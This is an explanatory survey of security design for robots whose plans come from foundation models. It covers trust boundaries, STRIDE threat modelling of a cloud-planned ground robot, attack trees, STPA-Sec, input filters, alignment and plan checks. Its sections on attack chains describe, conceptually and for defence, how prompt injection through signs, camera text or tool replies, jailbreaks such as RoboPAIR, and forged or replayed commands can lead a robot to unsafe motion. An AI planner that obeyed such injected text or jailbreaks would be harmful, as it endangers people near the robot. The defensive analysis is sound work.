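# Where to place security safeguards in robots and embodied AI

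## The layers of an AI-controlled robot and the trust boundaries between them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or a vehicle. Many recent systems use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to interpret instructions, plan tasks or produce the movements themselves. Earlier robots mostly worked from structured goals, sensor readings and fixed software interfaces. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot built on a foundation model may also take in free-form speech, text visible in the room, retrieved documents, records of earlier tasks and messages from other robots. Any of these inputs can change what the robot does, so altering something the model treats as a fact or an order can be enough for an attack, without breaking into a motor controller.

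Engineers can put safeguards at many points between a robot's inputs and its motors, but each safeguard covers only some of the routes from one to the other. Knowing how an instruction becomes a motion helps engineers judge where a safeguard belongs.

### From a request to a motion

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring the cup to the table. The request enters through a user interface, such as a microphone with speech recognition or a phone app. Cameras and other sensors record the room, and perception software identifies and locates the objects in the recordings. The result is the world state, the robot's working record of where the cup, the table, the people and its own arm are. A planner, often a language model, uses the request and the world state to produce a list of steps: drive to the counter, grasp the cup, drive to the table, put it down.

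An action interface then turns each step into an executable command, such as a call to a stored "grasp" skill with coordinates and a grip force. Middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's components, carries the call to the controller. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a common middleware. The controller calculates joint angles and speeds that the arm can reach, and the motors move the arm. The sensors record the changes in the room, and the cycle starts again.

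Liu and colleagues write this loop as a chain of representations:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's task, m the history, memory and retrieved information, and o the raw observation at time t. These feed the structured world state s, the model's internal reasoning h, the plan p and the executable action a. The action changes the robot's execution state r and then the physical surroundings x, which determine the next observation.

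Feedback lets a robot correct itself, but it can also magnify an error. If the recorded position of the cup is slightly off, the gripper may knock the cup sideways, and the next plan starts from a worse position. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass on how uncertain their results are, so a robot may act at full speed on a poor estimate. It also argues that a plan can be correct as language and still be dangerous, because words leave out force, friction and timing. For example, the plan "bring the cup to the table" has the same wording whether the cup is empty or full of boiling water.

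The parts of the loop are seldom all in one place or belong to one company. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four layers: physical hardware, operating system and middleware, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data. Device drivers and low-level signal lines connect the hardware to the middleware. Named message channels connect the middleware to the algorithms, and network links, remote interfaces and update services connect the robot to the cloud. The paper describes these connections as logical interfaces, whose physical location differs from robot to robot.

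### Robots with and without a readable plan

The planner in the cup example writes down its steps. Language models that choose among ready-made robot skills also do this, which makes their high-level decisions interpretable (*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. In the scheme from *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model usually serves as the planner, while a VLA covers both the planner and the policy, the module that selects each action.

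*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) calls a VLA "flat" if it works without a planner above it. A flat VLA takes in the request and camera images and outputs motion values. The world state, the reasoning and the plan may exist only as numbers inside the network. In that case, a safeguard that inspects plans has no readable plan to check.

Many systems fall between these two designs. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that turns vision and language into motor control, together with a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the reasoning model plans multi-step tasks and leaves motor execution to a VLA. In the previous generation, the planner gave the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step, and the VLA could also explain its reasoning in words (Google DeepMind, 2025).

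A plan written in readable text does not necessarily control the robot's motion. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that reasoning inside a single model does not necessarily create an interface between planning and action. Even when the planner and policy are separate stages, the policy usually receives the images and the original instruction as well as the plan. According to *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), training then rewards accurate motion but does not force the policy to derive that motion from the plan. A checker could approve "put the cup on the table" and the arm could still do something else. A plan check is fully effective only if the request can reach the motors solely through the plan.

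### Trust boundaries

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a trust boundary as a line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. A call across the line often needs authentication (proof of who is calling) and authorisation (permission from someone entitled to give it). The system may also need to validate or block data that crosses.

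Practitioners use the term "trust boundary" in different ways. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* lists three senses from a 2020 paper by Laurens Sion and colleagues (levels of trust, assumptions about what attackers can do, and information about deployment) and proposes a fourth, in which a boundary is created by a control that separates the parties. The fourth sense fits a robot poorly because it excludes unguarded crossings, which are the ones a designer most needs to find. A broader definition works better here, in which a trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust or that different parties control.

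The cup request crosses several trust boundaries. The user's words pass from a person to the robot. The camera records a room in which other people can put up signs or move objects. The planner may run on another company's servers. There are more boundaries inside the robot. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) counts a component as trusted if the application's owner or a vetted partner developed, built, tested and deployed it. Off-the-shelf components don't meet that definition, and the paper advises that trusted components should not trust off-the-shelf ones and that off-the-shelf components should not trust one another.

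### Where an attack enters and where it does harm

To describe an attack, Liu and colleagues use a tuple of four elements:

𝒜 = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the entry boundary, the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises. M is the mechanism, meaning the technique used. P is the propagation path, the later components (B₁, …, Bₖ) through which the compromise travels, and E is the final effect. Two attacks on the cup task show why the entry and the effect need separate entries:

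- misleading sign in the room → camera → plan → motion command → cup goes to the wrong place
- forged message on the robot's network → controller → cup goes to the wrong place

A bystander would see the same wrong movement in both cases. With the sign, the camera and text recognition work correctly, but the planner treats the sign's text as an order. The forged message never passes through the planner, so a better-behaved language model would not stop it. Feng and colleagues describe this second kind of attack, in which commands injected at the middleware bypass the decision-making software entirely.

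An attack can also take effect long after it enters the system. Someone who contaminates a model's training data may cause an unsafe movement months later, when a particular object comes into view. Liu and colleagues record the training data as the entry boundary here, even though the trigger is visual. Gong and colleagues also assign each risk to the layer that introduces it, but use broader categories. Liu and colleagues' finer scheme has twelve possible entry surfaces and takes some judgement to apply. They concede that this is especially true for VLAs, where perception, reasoning and action are hard to separate.

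### Five places for a safeguard

A safeguard is any mechanism that prevents, detects or limits an attack. An input filter checks text, images or sound before the model uses them. Alignment trains the model to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour, so it adds no separate component to the running robot.

A plan check is a component outside the planner that accepts or rejects a plan before the robot carries it out. Liu and colleagues regard this as a separation of privileges, since one component proposes the plan and another approves it. Further down, an action filter blocks or corrects individual motion commands just before execution. Some designs use control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for keeping the robot within safe states. Platform security protects the firmware, networks, accounts, middleware and updates that everything else runs on. *SROS2* (2022), for example, presents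 security tools for ROS 2.

Nearly every attack that makes a robot move wrongly has to pass through the motion commands, which is a good reason to choose an action filter if a robot can have only one safeguard. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) observes that such a filter can keep unsafe actions from the motors even after an attacker has compromised the plan. However, the filter's rules also need a trustworthy world state, and some harmful actions are not physically dangerous. A robot that hands the cup, or a parcel, smoothly and slowly to the wrong person breaks no speed or force limit. Some designs therefore check more than motion at this point. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "runtime admission" step that also verifies whether the task suits the robot's capabilities and whether the system's identity, configuration and health are in order.

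A placement mismatch exists when no safeguard on a threat's path to a physical effect can recognise and stop it. In an example from Moulard and colleagues, a robot follows a person at a speed proportional to the distance between them, and it gets that distance from a third-party object tracker. If a malicious tracker reports that the person is far away, the robot accelerates into them. A language input filter would find nothing, because the user's instruction is genuine and following the person is the right plan. Network authentication would not help either, because the tracker is a legitimate sender. An action filter could stop the robot, but only if it measured the distance with its own sensor. If it took the distance from the tracker, the mismatch would remain even with a safeguard on the path.

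### What an enforcing check needs

Computer security has an old standard for a check that other protections can rely on, called a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A reference monitor compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for its builders to be sure that their analysis and tests are complete.

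Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, GCOS III on the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could be counted as the check, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify, and several teams had broken into it.

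Protection mechanisms need to be small because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), ordinary use does not reveal flaws that open improper access paths. Ordinary users do not try those paths, so someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if the design is simple.

By this standard, the five kinds of safeguard differ a good deal. Alignment is a property of the component that needs checking, and nobody can inspect a large neural network line by line. A second language model that judges plans is separate from the planner but just as hard to verify. Liu and colleagues warn that it may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model or the same source of world state. A fixed speed limit in the motor controller comes closest to the standard, but if the limit sits upstream of the middleware, a command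 forged on the network reaches the motors without passing through it. The limit also depends on the data it uses. Robots often store their joint limits in a file, and Moulard and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the file system could remove them.

The reference monitor is an imperfect fit for robots. Anderson's list specifies which user may read which file, regardless of the physical surroundings. But whether a robot arm may move 30 centimetres to the left depends on who is standing there, so a robot's check needs current information about the world as well as a list of permissions. Anderson also assumed that other measures would identify users, physically protect the equipment and secure communications. In a robot, platform security handles much of this.

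### Security and safety

Safety covers harm from any cause, including worn parts, misread images and bad luck, while security concerns people who intend to interfere. A contributor to Open Robotics Discourse's *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?* explained that safety keeps the robot from harming people, and security keeps people from changing the robot's behaviour. A single event often involves both. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a laser-based distance sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there, which can happen because of an attacker's light pulse or an unlucky reflection.

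The distinction matters for design because attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt to safeguards. Two independent sensors will rarely fail in the same way at the same moment by chance, but an attacker can target both. Saltzer and Schroeder did not count a feature as protection if it only prevented mistakes, however useful it was. By that standard, collision avoidance that assumes its sensor data is genuine is a safety feature, and it is a security safeguard only to the extent that it still works when someone falsifies the data.

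For any attack on a robot, then, the analysis comes down to a few questions:

- Where does the threat enter?
- Which safeguards lie on its path from there to the motors?
- Can any of them recognise it from the information available at that point?
- What information must those safeguards trust, and could the same attacker have changed it?

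## A threat model of a ground robot planned by a cloud language model

Engineers can find where threats enter a robot by drawing the system, marking its trust boundaries and examining everything that crosses them, a method known as threat modelling. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies this method to a ground robot whose plans come from a language model on another company's servers. The robot is an untested design on paper, but the design is detailed enough to trace an attack from its entry to the resulting movement and to see which safeguards it meets on the way.

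### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes a version from Microsoft with four basic elements: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (information in motion) and external entities (people, services and machines outside the system). Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. For the household robot in the cup example, the planner would be a process, the saved map of the kitchen a data store, the spoken request a data flow and the person an external entity.

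A threat analysis based on a diagram can miss threats involving anything the diagram leaves out. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a sales database whose first diagram shows data going in but nobody reading it, so a review would miss any threat involving the readers. They advise checking that every data store has both a writer and a reader. On a robot, this check would mean asking which programs can write to the planner's memory.

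Reviewers then go through the diagram with a list of six threat types whose initials spell STRIDE. Each type violates a property that a secure system should have:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A rogue server poses as the language model service |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a movement command on its way to the robot |
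| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An operator denies giving an order, and no log can settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper learns the robot's position and route |
| Denial of service | Availability | Jamming cuts the robot off from its planner |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains an administrator's permissions |

Reviewers usually work through the diagram in one of two ways. In STRIDE per element, they check which threats apply to each element separately. A process, for instance, is open to all six STRIDE threat types, but a data flow is open only to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. In STRIDE per interaction, they consider a sender, a receiver and the data flow between them together. Nagaraja and colleagues chose STRIDE per interaction because it draws attention to boundary crossings, where assumptions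 about trust change.

The choice between STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction may not matter much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system. On average, 40% of the threats listed by a per-element team were correct, against 43% for a per-interaction team, and the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied far more among teams using the same variant, from no correct threats to more than 80%. Experts would probably do better, since most of the students were new to secure design methods and some of their threats were marked wrong only because they lacked a description. Still, the spread suggests that the results of a STRIDE analysis depend heavily on who carries it out.

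### The robot and its two trust boundaries

The modelled robot works with an edge server, a computer near the robot that collects observations and organises the planning. A task passes through the system as follows:

1. An operator submits a task in ordinary language through the user interface.
2. A prompt builder combines the task with a description of the scene, a record of earlier steps and a stored set of safety rules.
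3. The edge server sends this package to the language model in the cloud, which returns a plan.
4. The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the work, matches the steps of the plan to a library of robot skills and sends commands over a wireless link.
5. The robot carries out the commands and sends back sensor data and status reports.

The scene description draws on the robot's sensors and a separate camera that overlooks the workspace. The edge server can also get information such as maps or weather from outside services, and the language model can call such services itself while planning.

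The language model receives the safety rules only as text in its prompt. If the model returns a plan that breaks them, no component in this design enforces them.

Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. The operator, the language model, the external camera, the outside services and the physical surroundings are outside both. They treat the language model as an untrusted adviser whose plans may be unsafe even if nobody has attacked it. The possible attackers include someone on the network, a malicious outside service, someone who manipulates what the cameras see, someone with physical access to the robot's hardware, and an operator, who may unknowingly pass on a harmful instruction. None of them starts with privileged access to the system's computers.

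The modellers choose how many boundaries to draw. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight trust zones and assumes that data flows within a zone are secure. The robot model has only two boundaries and puts the user interface, the prompt builder and the orchestrator in a single zone, so its analysis of boundary crossings leaves out the data flows between them. In a disagreement described by Hernan and colleagues, a strict theorist would ignore such internal flows because everything inside the boundary is trusted, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues recommend giving internal flows some attention, but less than exposed ones.

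### What enters at the six crossings

Data or physical effects cross the two boundaries in six places. Nagaraja and colleagues sort the threats at these crossings into three categories. Conventional threats target networks and computers, for example with stolen passwords. Adversarial threats manipulate the input of machine-learning software so that the software misreads a scene. Conversational threats use language to change what the language model does. The best known is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text from an attacker.

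| Crossing | What passes | Conventional threats | Adversarial threats | Conversational threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Stolen logins, altered tasks or reports | None listed | Prompt injection in the task |
| Edge server and language model | Prompts out, plans back | Altered prompts or plans, a fake model service | None listed | Unsafe plans, leaked safety rules |
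| External camera and edge server | Video in | Replaced or altered video | Images that hide or disguise objects | Text in view that becomes an instruction |
| Outside services and the planning system | Requests out, information back | False information from a spoofed service | None listed | Instructions hidden in the information |
| Edge server and robot (wireless link) | Commands out, sensor data and status back | Altered, replayed or blocked commands | Altered sensor data that misleads perception | Injected text in the robot's camera images |
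| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, sensor readings in | False satellite positioning signals | Deceptive signs, phantom obstacles | Text placed in view of the robot's camera |

Every crossing is exposed to at least two of the categories, and the external camera, the wireless link and the surroundings are exposed to all three. A safeguard against one category therefore leaves a crossing open to the others. For example, authenticating the camera's video would detect a substituted stream but not a malicious sign in front of the camera, because the video of the sign is genuine.

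The connection to the language model carries the most consequential data in the system, since the returned plans become physical commands. It is also a privacy risk, because each prompt sends the task, the scene, the history and the safety rules to a company that may keep them.

Either the edge server or the language model can request information from an outside service. If the edge server makes the request, it at least sees the reply. If the language model makes it, the exchange takes place between the model's provider and the outside service. This exchange never crosses the edge server's boundary, but Nagaraja and colleagues include it because the reply can shape a plan that does cross it.

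An attacker on the wireless link can do damage by falsifying the robot's reports as well as the commands sent to it. If they change a status message so that a failed manoeuvre appears to have succeeded, the orchestrator plans the next step from the wrong position. Similarly, altered status reports at the user interface can hide unsafe behaviour from the operator, the one person who might intervene.

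Repudiation is a problem at all six crossings because no component in the design keeps logs that would reveal tampering. After an accident, investigators could not tell whether the cause was an operator's instruction, the model's plan, a false sensor reading or an altered message.

### Three attack chains

A list of threats at each crossing does not show how an attack travels. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore trace three chains from an entry point to an unsafe movement:

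- malicious instruction: operator → language model → wireless link → surroundings
- malicious image: surroundings → external camera → language model → wireless link → surroundings
- malicious tool result: outside service → language model → wireless link → surroundings

In the malicious instruction chain, the user interface checks the format of the task but cannot tell whether its intent is hostile. The prompt builder adds the usual context, and the edge server sends the package to the cloud. If the instruction overrides the safety rules in the same prompt, the model returns a plan that might, for instance, take the robot into a restricted area. The orchestrator checks the plan's format and sends the commands. No separate component checks what the plan would do. Nagaraja and colleagues call this missing component a "semantic firewall". Without one, safety depends entirely on the language model's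 alignment, which the malicious instruction is meant to defeat.

This finding partly reflects how the threat model was set up. The modeled system has no plan check, and the analysis traces what follows from its absence. The chain therefore shows what a check would have to stop, but not how many real robots lack one.

The malicious image chain depends on software that turns the camera's view into a written description, which the prompt builder places in the same prompt as the operator's task. Words on a sign can then influence the whole plan, whereas fooling an ordinary vision system causes a misreading, such as a barrier that the software takes for open floor. A filter on the external camera's video would not block this attack completely, because the robot's own camera can also capture a sign, and its images reach the edge server over the wireless link.

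In an attack through a malicious tool result, the language model queries an outside service and the reply contains a hidden instruction, such as a false site policy. The model takes this instruction into account in its plan. The edge server receives only the plan, without the harmful text or any record that the model queried a service.

The evidence for the three chains is uneven. For the malicious instruction, Nagaraja and colleagues cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two research projects that made robots perform harmful physical actions. For the malicious image, they cite work in which attackers controlled a model's output through instructions inside pictures. For the tool result, they cite attacks on software applications that use language models. The image and tool-result experiments support individual links of their chains, but none followed an attack all the way to a moving robot.

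All three attacks could also continue after the task in which they begin. If the system saves the attacker's text in its memory or stored rules, the prompt builder will include it in later prompts, and the attacker needs no further access.

### A placement audit

The chains can serve as a test of where to put safeguards. For each chain, the table below records whether a safeguard lies on the path from the entry point to the motors. The table is a worked example based on the threat model, not a result from Nagaraja and colleagues.

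| Chain | Filter on operator's text | Filter on external camera | Model alignment | Check before dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | On the path | Not on the path | On the path, but the attack's target | On the path |
| Malicious image | Not on the path | On the path | On the path, but the attack's target | On the path |
| Malicious tool result | Not on the path | Not on the path | On the path, but the attack's target | On the path |

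A filter on the operator's text covers only one of the three attack chains, however good the filter is. Alignment covers all three, but each attack succeeds by getting the language model to produce an unsafe plan. The best single place for a check in this threat model is therefore on the edge server, just before it sends commands to the robot. All three chains pass through that point, and the check can be separate from the language model.

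The check must also be able to recognise a bad plan. It needs a map of restricted areas to reject a route through one, and the robot's location to reject full speed in a narrow corridor. A malicious image could have altered the written scene description, so it would be safer to give the check coordinates, speeds and fixed limits that the attacker's text cannot change.

The check also needs a record of what the operator authorised, so that it can stop a robot that drives carefully to the wrong building. Nagaraja and colleagues note that their orchestrator has no such record and may therefore use skills that go beyond the task. Labelling each piece of information with its source could help, as the delivery robot case will show.

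The position of the check on the edge server also matters. The orchestrator uses the skill library to translate plan steps into commands, and an attacker could have put a harmful program in that library under a trusted name. The plan would then look fine even though the command was harmful. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) raises a related problem, that the translation can turn a vague plan into a more powerful action than the task requires. A check after the translation can examine the actual commands, but it also needs the original plan and task to judge what the commands are for.

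The edge server is also vulnerable because it is a shared computer. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how a malformed image or model response could let an attacker run programs on it. The attacker might then switch off a check running on the same machine. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof is therefore a reason to run the check in a protected environment or on separate hardware.

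Besides checking the plan, designers could defend against a malicious tool result by preventing the language model from calling outside services directly and routing all its requests through the edge server. The server could then filter and log the replies, although the filter might still miss a well-hidden instruction.

### Attacks that bypass the edge server

The audit changes when it includes attacks that occur after the check. An attacker on the wireless link might alter a command that the edge server has already approved. Authentication lets the robot reject altered messages, but an attacker might also record a genuine command and resend it later, when a person is standing in the way. To reject the copy, the robot also needs proof that the message is recent.

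Jamming is harder to handle from the edge server because a stop command would not reach the robot. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely. The obvious remedy is a timer on the robot that brings it to a safe stop if no fresh command arrives in time.

The robot therefore needs its own check, close to the motors. This check can measure distances and speeds as the robot moves, whereas the edge server relies on data sent over the wireless link. But the edge server has access to the task and the plan, which cannot be determined from a single motor command. The two checks cover different failures, so removing either would leave a gap. Microsoft similarly advises software designers to assume that attackers will bypass or disable the other layers of defence.

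Two checks can still fail together if they depend on the same data. An attacker with lasting physical access to the robot could insert a device between the camera and the onboard computer and change the images before any software receives them. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a working demonstration of this kind of attack. If both checks rely on that camera to detect people, both may approve a movement towards a person whom the attacker has removed from the images. Encrypting the wireless link would not prevent this, because the attacker changes the images before the robot sends them.

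A second sensor of a different type, such as a bumper switch or a laser distance sensor, would make the attack harder, although the same threat model includes attacks that make laser sensors detect phantom obstacles. The hardware and firmware also need protection, because someone who can replace the robot's firmware during maintenance could change its safety limits and disable the last check before the motors.

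### Attack trees

Nagaraja and colleagues also draw the malicious instruction chain as an attack tree, a method that Schneier (1999) illustrated in *Attack Trees* with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Alternatives, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, form an OR node, which succeeds if any one of them succeeds. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers. Steps that are all required, like these, form an AND node, which fails if any one of them fails.

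An attack on the robot requires three conditions, joined at an AND node, so preventing any one of them stops it. A malicious instruction must enter the system, the language model must turn it into an unsafe plan, and the system must lack a check that would catch the plan. The third condition is a property of the design, so the designers can remove it themselves.

The same logic explains the audit table. Let I₁, I₂ and I₃ stand for malicious content that arrives through the operator, the external camera and an outside service. U means that the model produces an unsafe plan, and C means that the check on the edge server catches it. An unsafe movement H then requires:

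H = (I₁ ∨ I₂ ∨ I₃) ∧ U ∧ ¬C

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A perfect filter on the operator's text removes I₁, but the attacker still has I₂ and I₃. A perfect check before dispatch makes C true for every unsafe plan, so H can't occur by any of the three routes. If W stands for a dangerous command that someone inserts on the wireless link, and R for a check on the robot that catches the movement, the formula becomes:

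H = {[(I₁ ∨ I₂ ∨ I₃) ∧ U ∧ ¬C] ∨ W} ∧ ¬R

The check on the edge server does not affect W, while the check on the robot applies to everything inside the outer brackets. C and R are separate conditions in the formula, but tampering with a shared camera could make both checks fail at once.

Labelling each branch of the tree "possible" or "impossible" is often too crude, because real safeguards are imperfect. A filter that stops nine attempts out of ten may only delay an attacker who can keep trying. Each branch can instead be labelled with the cost of the attack. An OR node then costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone for $20,000. Paying that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, raises the cost of the attack only to $60,000, because the attacker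 can threaten them for that amount instead. Similarly, a better filter on the robot's user interface makes an attack harder only up to the point where putting up a sign or compromising an outside service is easier.

### Starting from unsafe actions

Analysts using STRIDE start with the parts of a system and ask how someone might attack them. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), an extension of the safety method STPA, they start instead with the losses that the designers want to prevent, such as an injury or a failed delivery. They then draw which components control which others, look for commands that could lead to such a loss, and finally ask what might cause those commands, including attacks. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presents this as a shift of attention from the threat to the structure that let the system become vulnerable.

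A command can be unsafe in four ways. For a ground robot's command to drive forward, these might be:

- The robot drives forward while a person is in its path.
- It fails to drive forward when it needs to clear an emergency exit.
- It drives forward too early, before a door has opened.
- It keeps driving for too long and passes its stopping point.

Jamming or a faulty radio could cause the last case. A rule that the robot must stop when no fresh command arrives covers both, and analysts can arrive at that rule without knowing who might jam the link or why. The method is also good at finding failures in which each component works as designed. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a ship's ballast system, which pumps water in and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced, and identified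 17 unsafe control actions for the command to start the pump. In one, the engine controller passes on wrong values that it received from the bridge, and the pump follows them and moves the wrong amount of water.

STPA-Sec is less helpful for finding how an attacker could get in. Sahay and colleagues point out that it can identify a compromised engine controller as a cause of danger without showing how someone might compromise it. It can also miss attacks that do not lead to a dangerous command, such as eavesdropping. STRIDE covers these, but leaves out accidents and much of the physical side of a system. Sahay and colleagues therefore suggest feeding the threats from STRIDE into STPA-Sec.

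A study of an autonomous boat supports the combination. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, applied STPA-Sec to a three-metre model ship and then added other methods. A data flow diagram revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components, and an attack tree revealed one. The team already knew the boat from an earlier analysis, so familiarity may account for some of the additional threats. These threats still fit the explanation that a diagram of control commands tends to leave out data that does not directly steer the boat.

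STPA-Sec helps define what a check must prevent, such as movement towards a person. STRIDE and the attack chains help determine where to place the check and which of its inputs an attacker could change. STPA is also spreading to systems without a readable plan. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to neural networks that have learned to control a machine by trial and error.

### What the model leaves open

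Nagaraja and colleagues modelled one robot, did not test the chains on a physical machine, and gave no likelihoods. Their audit table shows that a check before dispatch covers three chains and a filter on operator input only one, but not how much risk either removes. If nearly all attackers came through the user interface, the filter might be more valuable than this count implies. The risk removed also depends on how often each safeguard recognises an attack, which experiments with filters and plan checks have begun to measure.

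The threat model excludes groups of robots and attackers who tamper with the language model's training data or supply chain. The check before dispatch might still catch an unsafe plan from a tampered model, because it examines the plan regardless of where it came from. But the chains provide no evidence that it would, and a subtle change to the language model could produce unsafe plans that stay within all the limits.

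Other robots would need their own diagrams. Nagaraja and colleagues expect a drone's wireless link to be more exposed because it covers longer distances, and its hardware to be harder to tamper with during use. Running the language model on the robot would remove the network attacks on prompts and plans. It would also put the planner and the last check before the motors inside the same trust boundary, so designers would have to replace the separation that the network had provided.

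## Filters, alignment and plan checks against harmful instructions

The ground robot modelled by Nagaraja and colleagues relies solely on the language model's alignment to stop a harmful request. Other researchers have built and tested safeguards against such requests. In most of their tests, someone with ordinary access makes a harmful request through the robot's normal user interface. Engineers can filter the request before it reaches the planner, train the planner to refuse it, or check the resulting plan.

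Harmful requests are harder to define for robots than for chatbots, because the same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. The attacker's task is also harder because, as Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues explain in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), the planner has to produce commands that the robot can carry out. Jailbreaks, wordings that get around a model's training to refuse, often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. In 2024, the RoboPAIR project overcame this with an automated method that worked even on commercial robots, which prompted much of the research on safeguards.

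### Filtering the request

An input filter needs a definition of a harmful request. *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses research on public worries about drones to define seven categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, privacy violations, malfunction, discrimination or hate, harassment, and illegal assistance. Some of these mean something different for a robot than for a chatbot. For example, a chatbot violates privacy by disclosing personal information, while a drone does so by filming someone. The malfunction category covers requests that would damage the machine itself, such as an order to hit an obstacle, which the categories used for chatbots do not include.

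The Pinpoint filter was trained on 70% of a dataset that combined drone and household instructions. GPT-4 wrote the drone instructions, and a second language model rephrased them, sometimes in ways that made the harmful intent harder to spot. This produced 9,435 drone instructions, 4,875 of them harmful. The 750 household instructions came from SafeAgentBench, an existing test set.

Pinpoint addresses a problem that is common in robots. The planner receives the user's request inside a much longer text that describes the robot, its skills and the required output format. This surrounding text is harmless, and it can hide a harmful request from a filter that classifies everything together. Pinpoint therefore works as follows:

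1. The software marks where the user's instruction begins and ends.
2. Partway through the language model's computation, Pinpoint extracts a numerical summary of the instruction alone.
3. A small classifier labels the summary as harmful or safe.
4. If the label is "harmful", the system stops the language model before it produces a plan and returns a refusal.

On ten open models, with surrounding texts that were not in the training data, Pinpoint classified an average of 94.58% of instructions correctly, compared with about 75% for the best of three earlier methods. Each check took 0.002 seconds, which is negligible compared with the time a planner needs. Pinpoint missed 4.9% of harmful instructions and blocked 6.0% of safe ones. At those rates, a household that gives its robot 50 safe requests a day would see about three of them blocked, and an attacker with many different harmful requests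 would get about one in twenty through.

A determined attacker would probably do better than that, because the test instructions came from the same sources as the training instructions and the tests did not include attacks that search for wordings Pinpoint misses. Pinpoint also needs access to the language model's internal computation, so a company that rents a closed model over the network, like the one in the ground robot's design, would depend on the model's provider to install it. Pinpoint classifies only the instruction, so it cannot tell whether someone is standing under the box that the user wants the robot to drop.

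### Training the planner to refuse

Unlike a filter of this kind, a planner also receives images or a description of the scene, so alignment can in principle take the surroundings into account. Alignment worked well against plainly worded harmful requests in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), where a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with only 1.3% of them. With the same requests in a jailbreak template, the planner complied with 82.3%, and RoboPAIR raised the figure to 92.3%.

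Google DeepMind tests newer models with the ASIMOV series of benchmarks. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), builds scenarios from hospital injury reports and tests whether models comply with operating limits they are given, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kilograms. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner that directs other software refuses unsafe calls to that software, judges whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Some important abilities remain untested. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the video part of the second version measures when a model predicts that someone should intervene, but not how long a physical robot takes to respond.

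The current version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and contains hundreds of instructions that disguise unsafe requests, set in dozens of scenes. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2.

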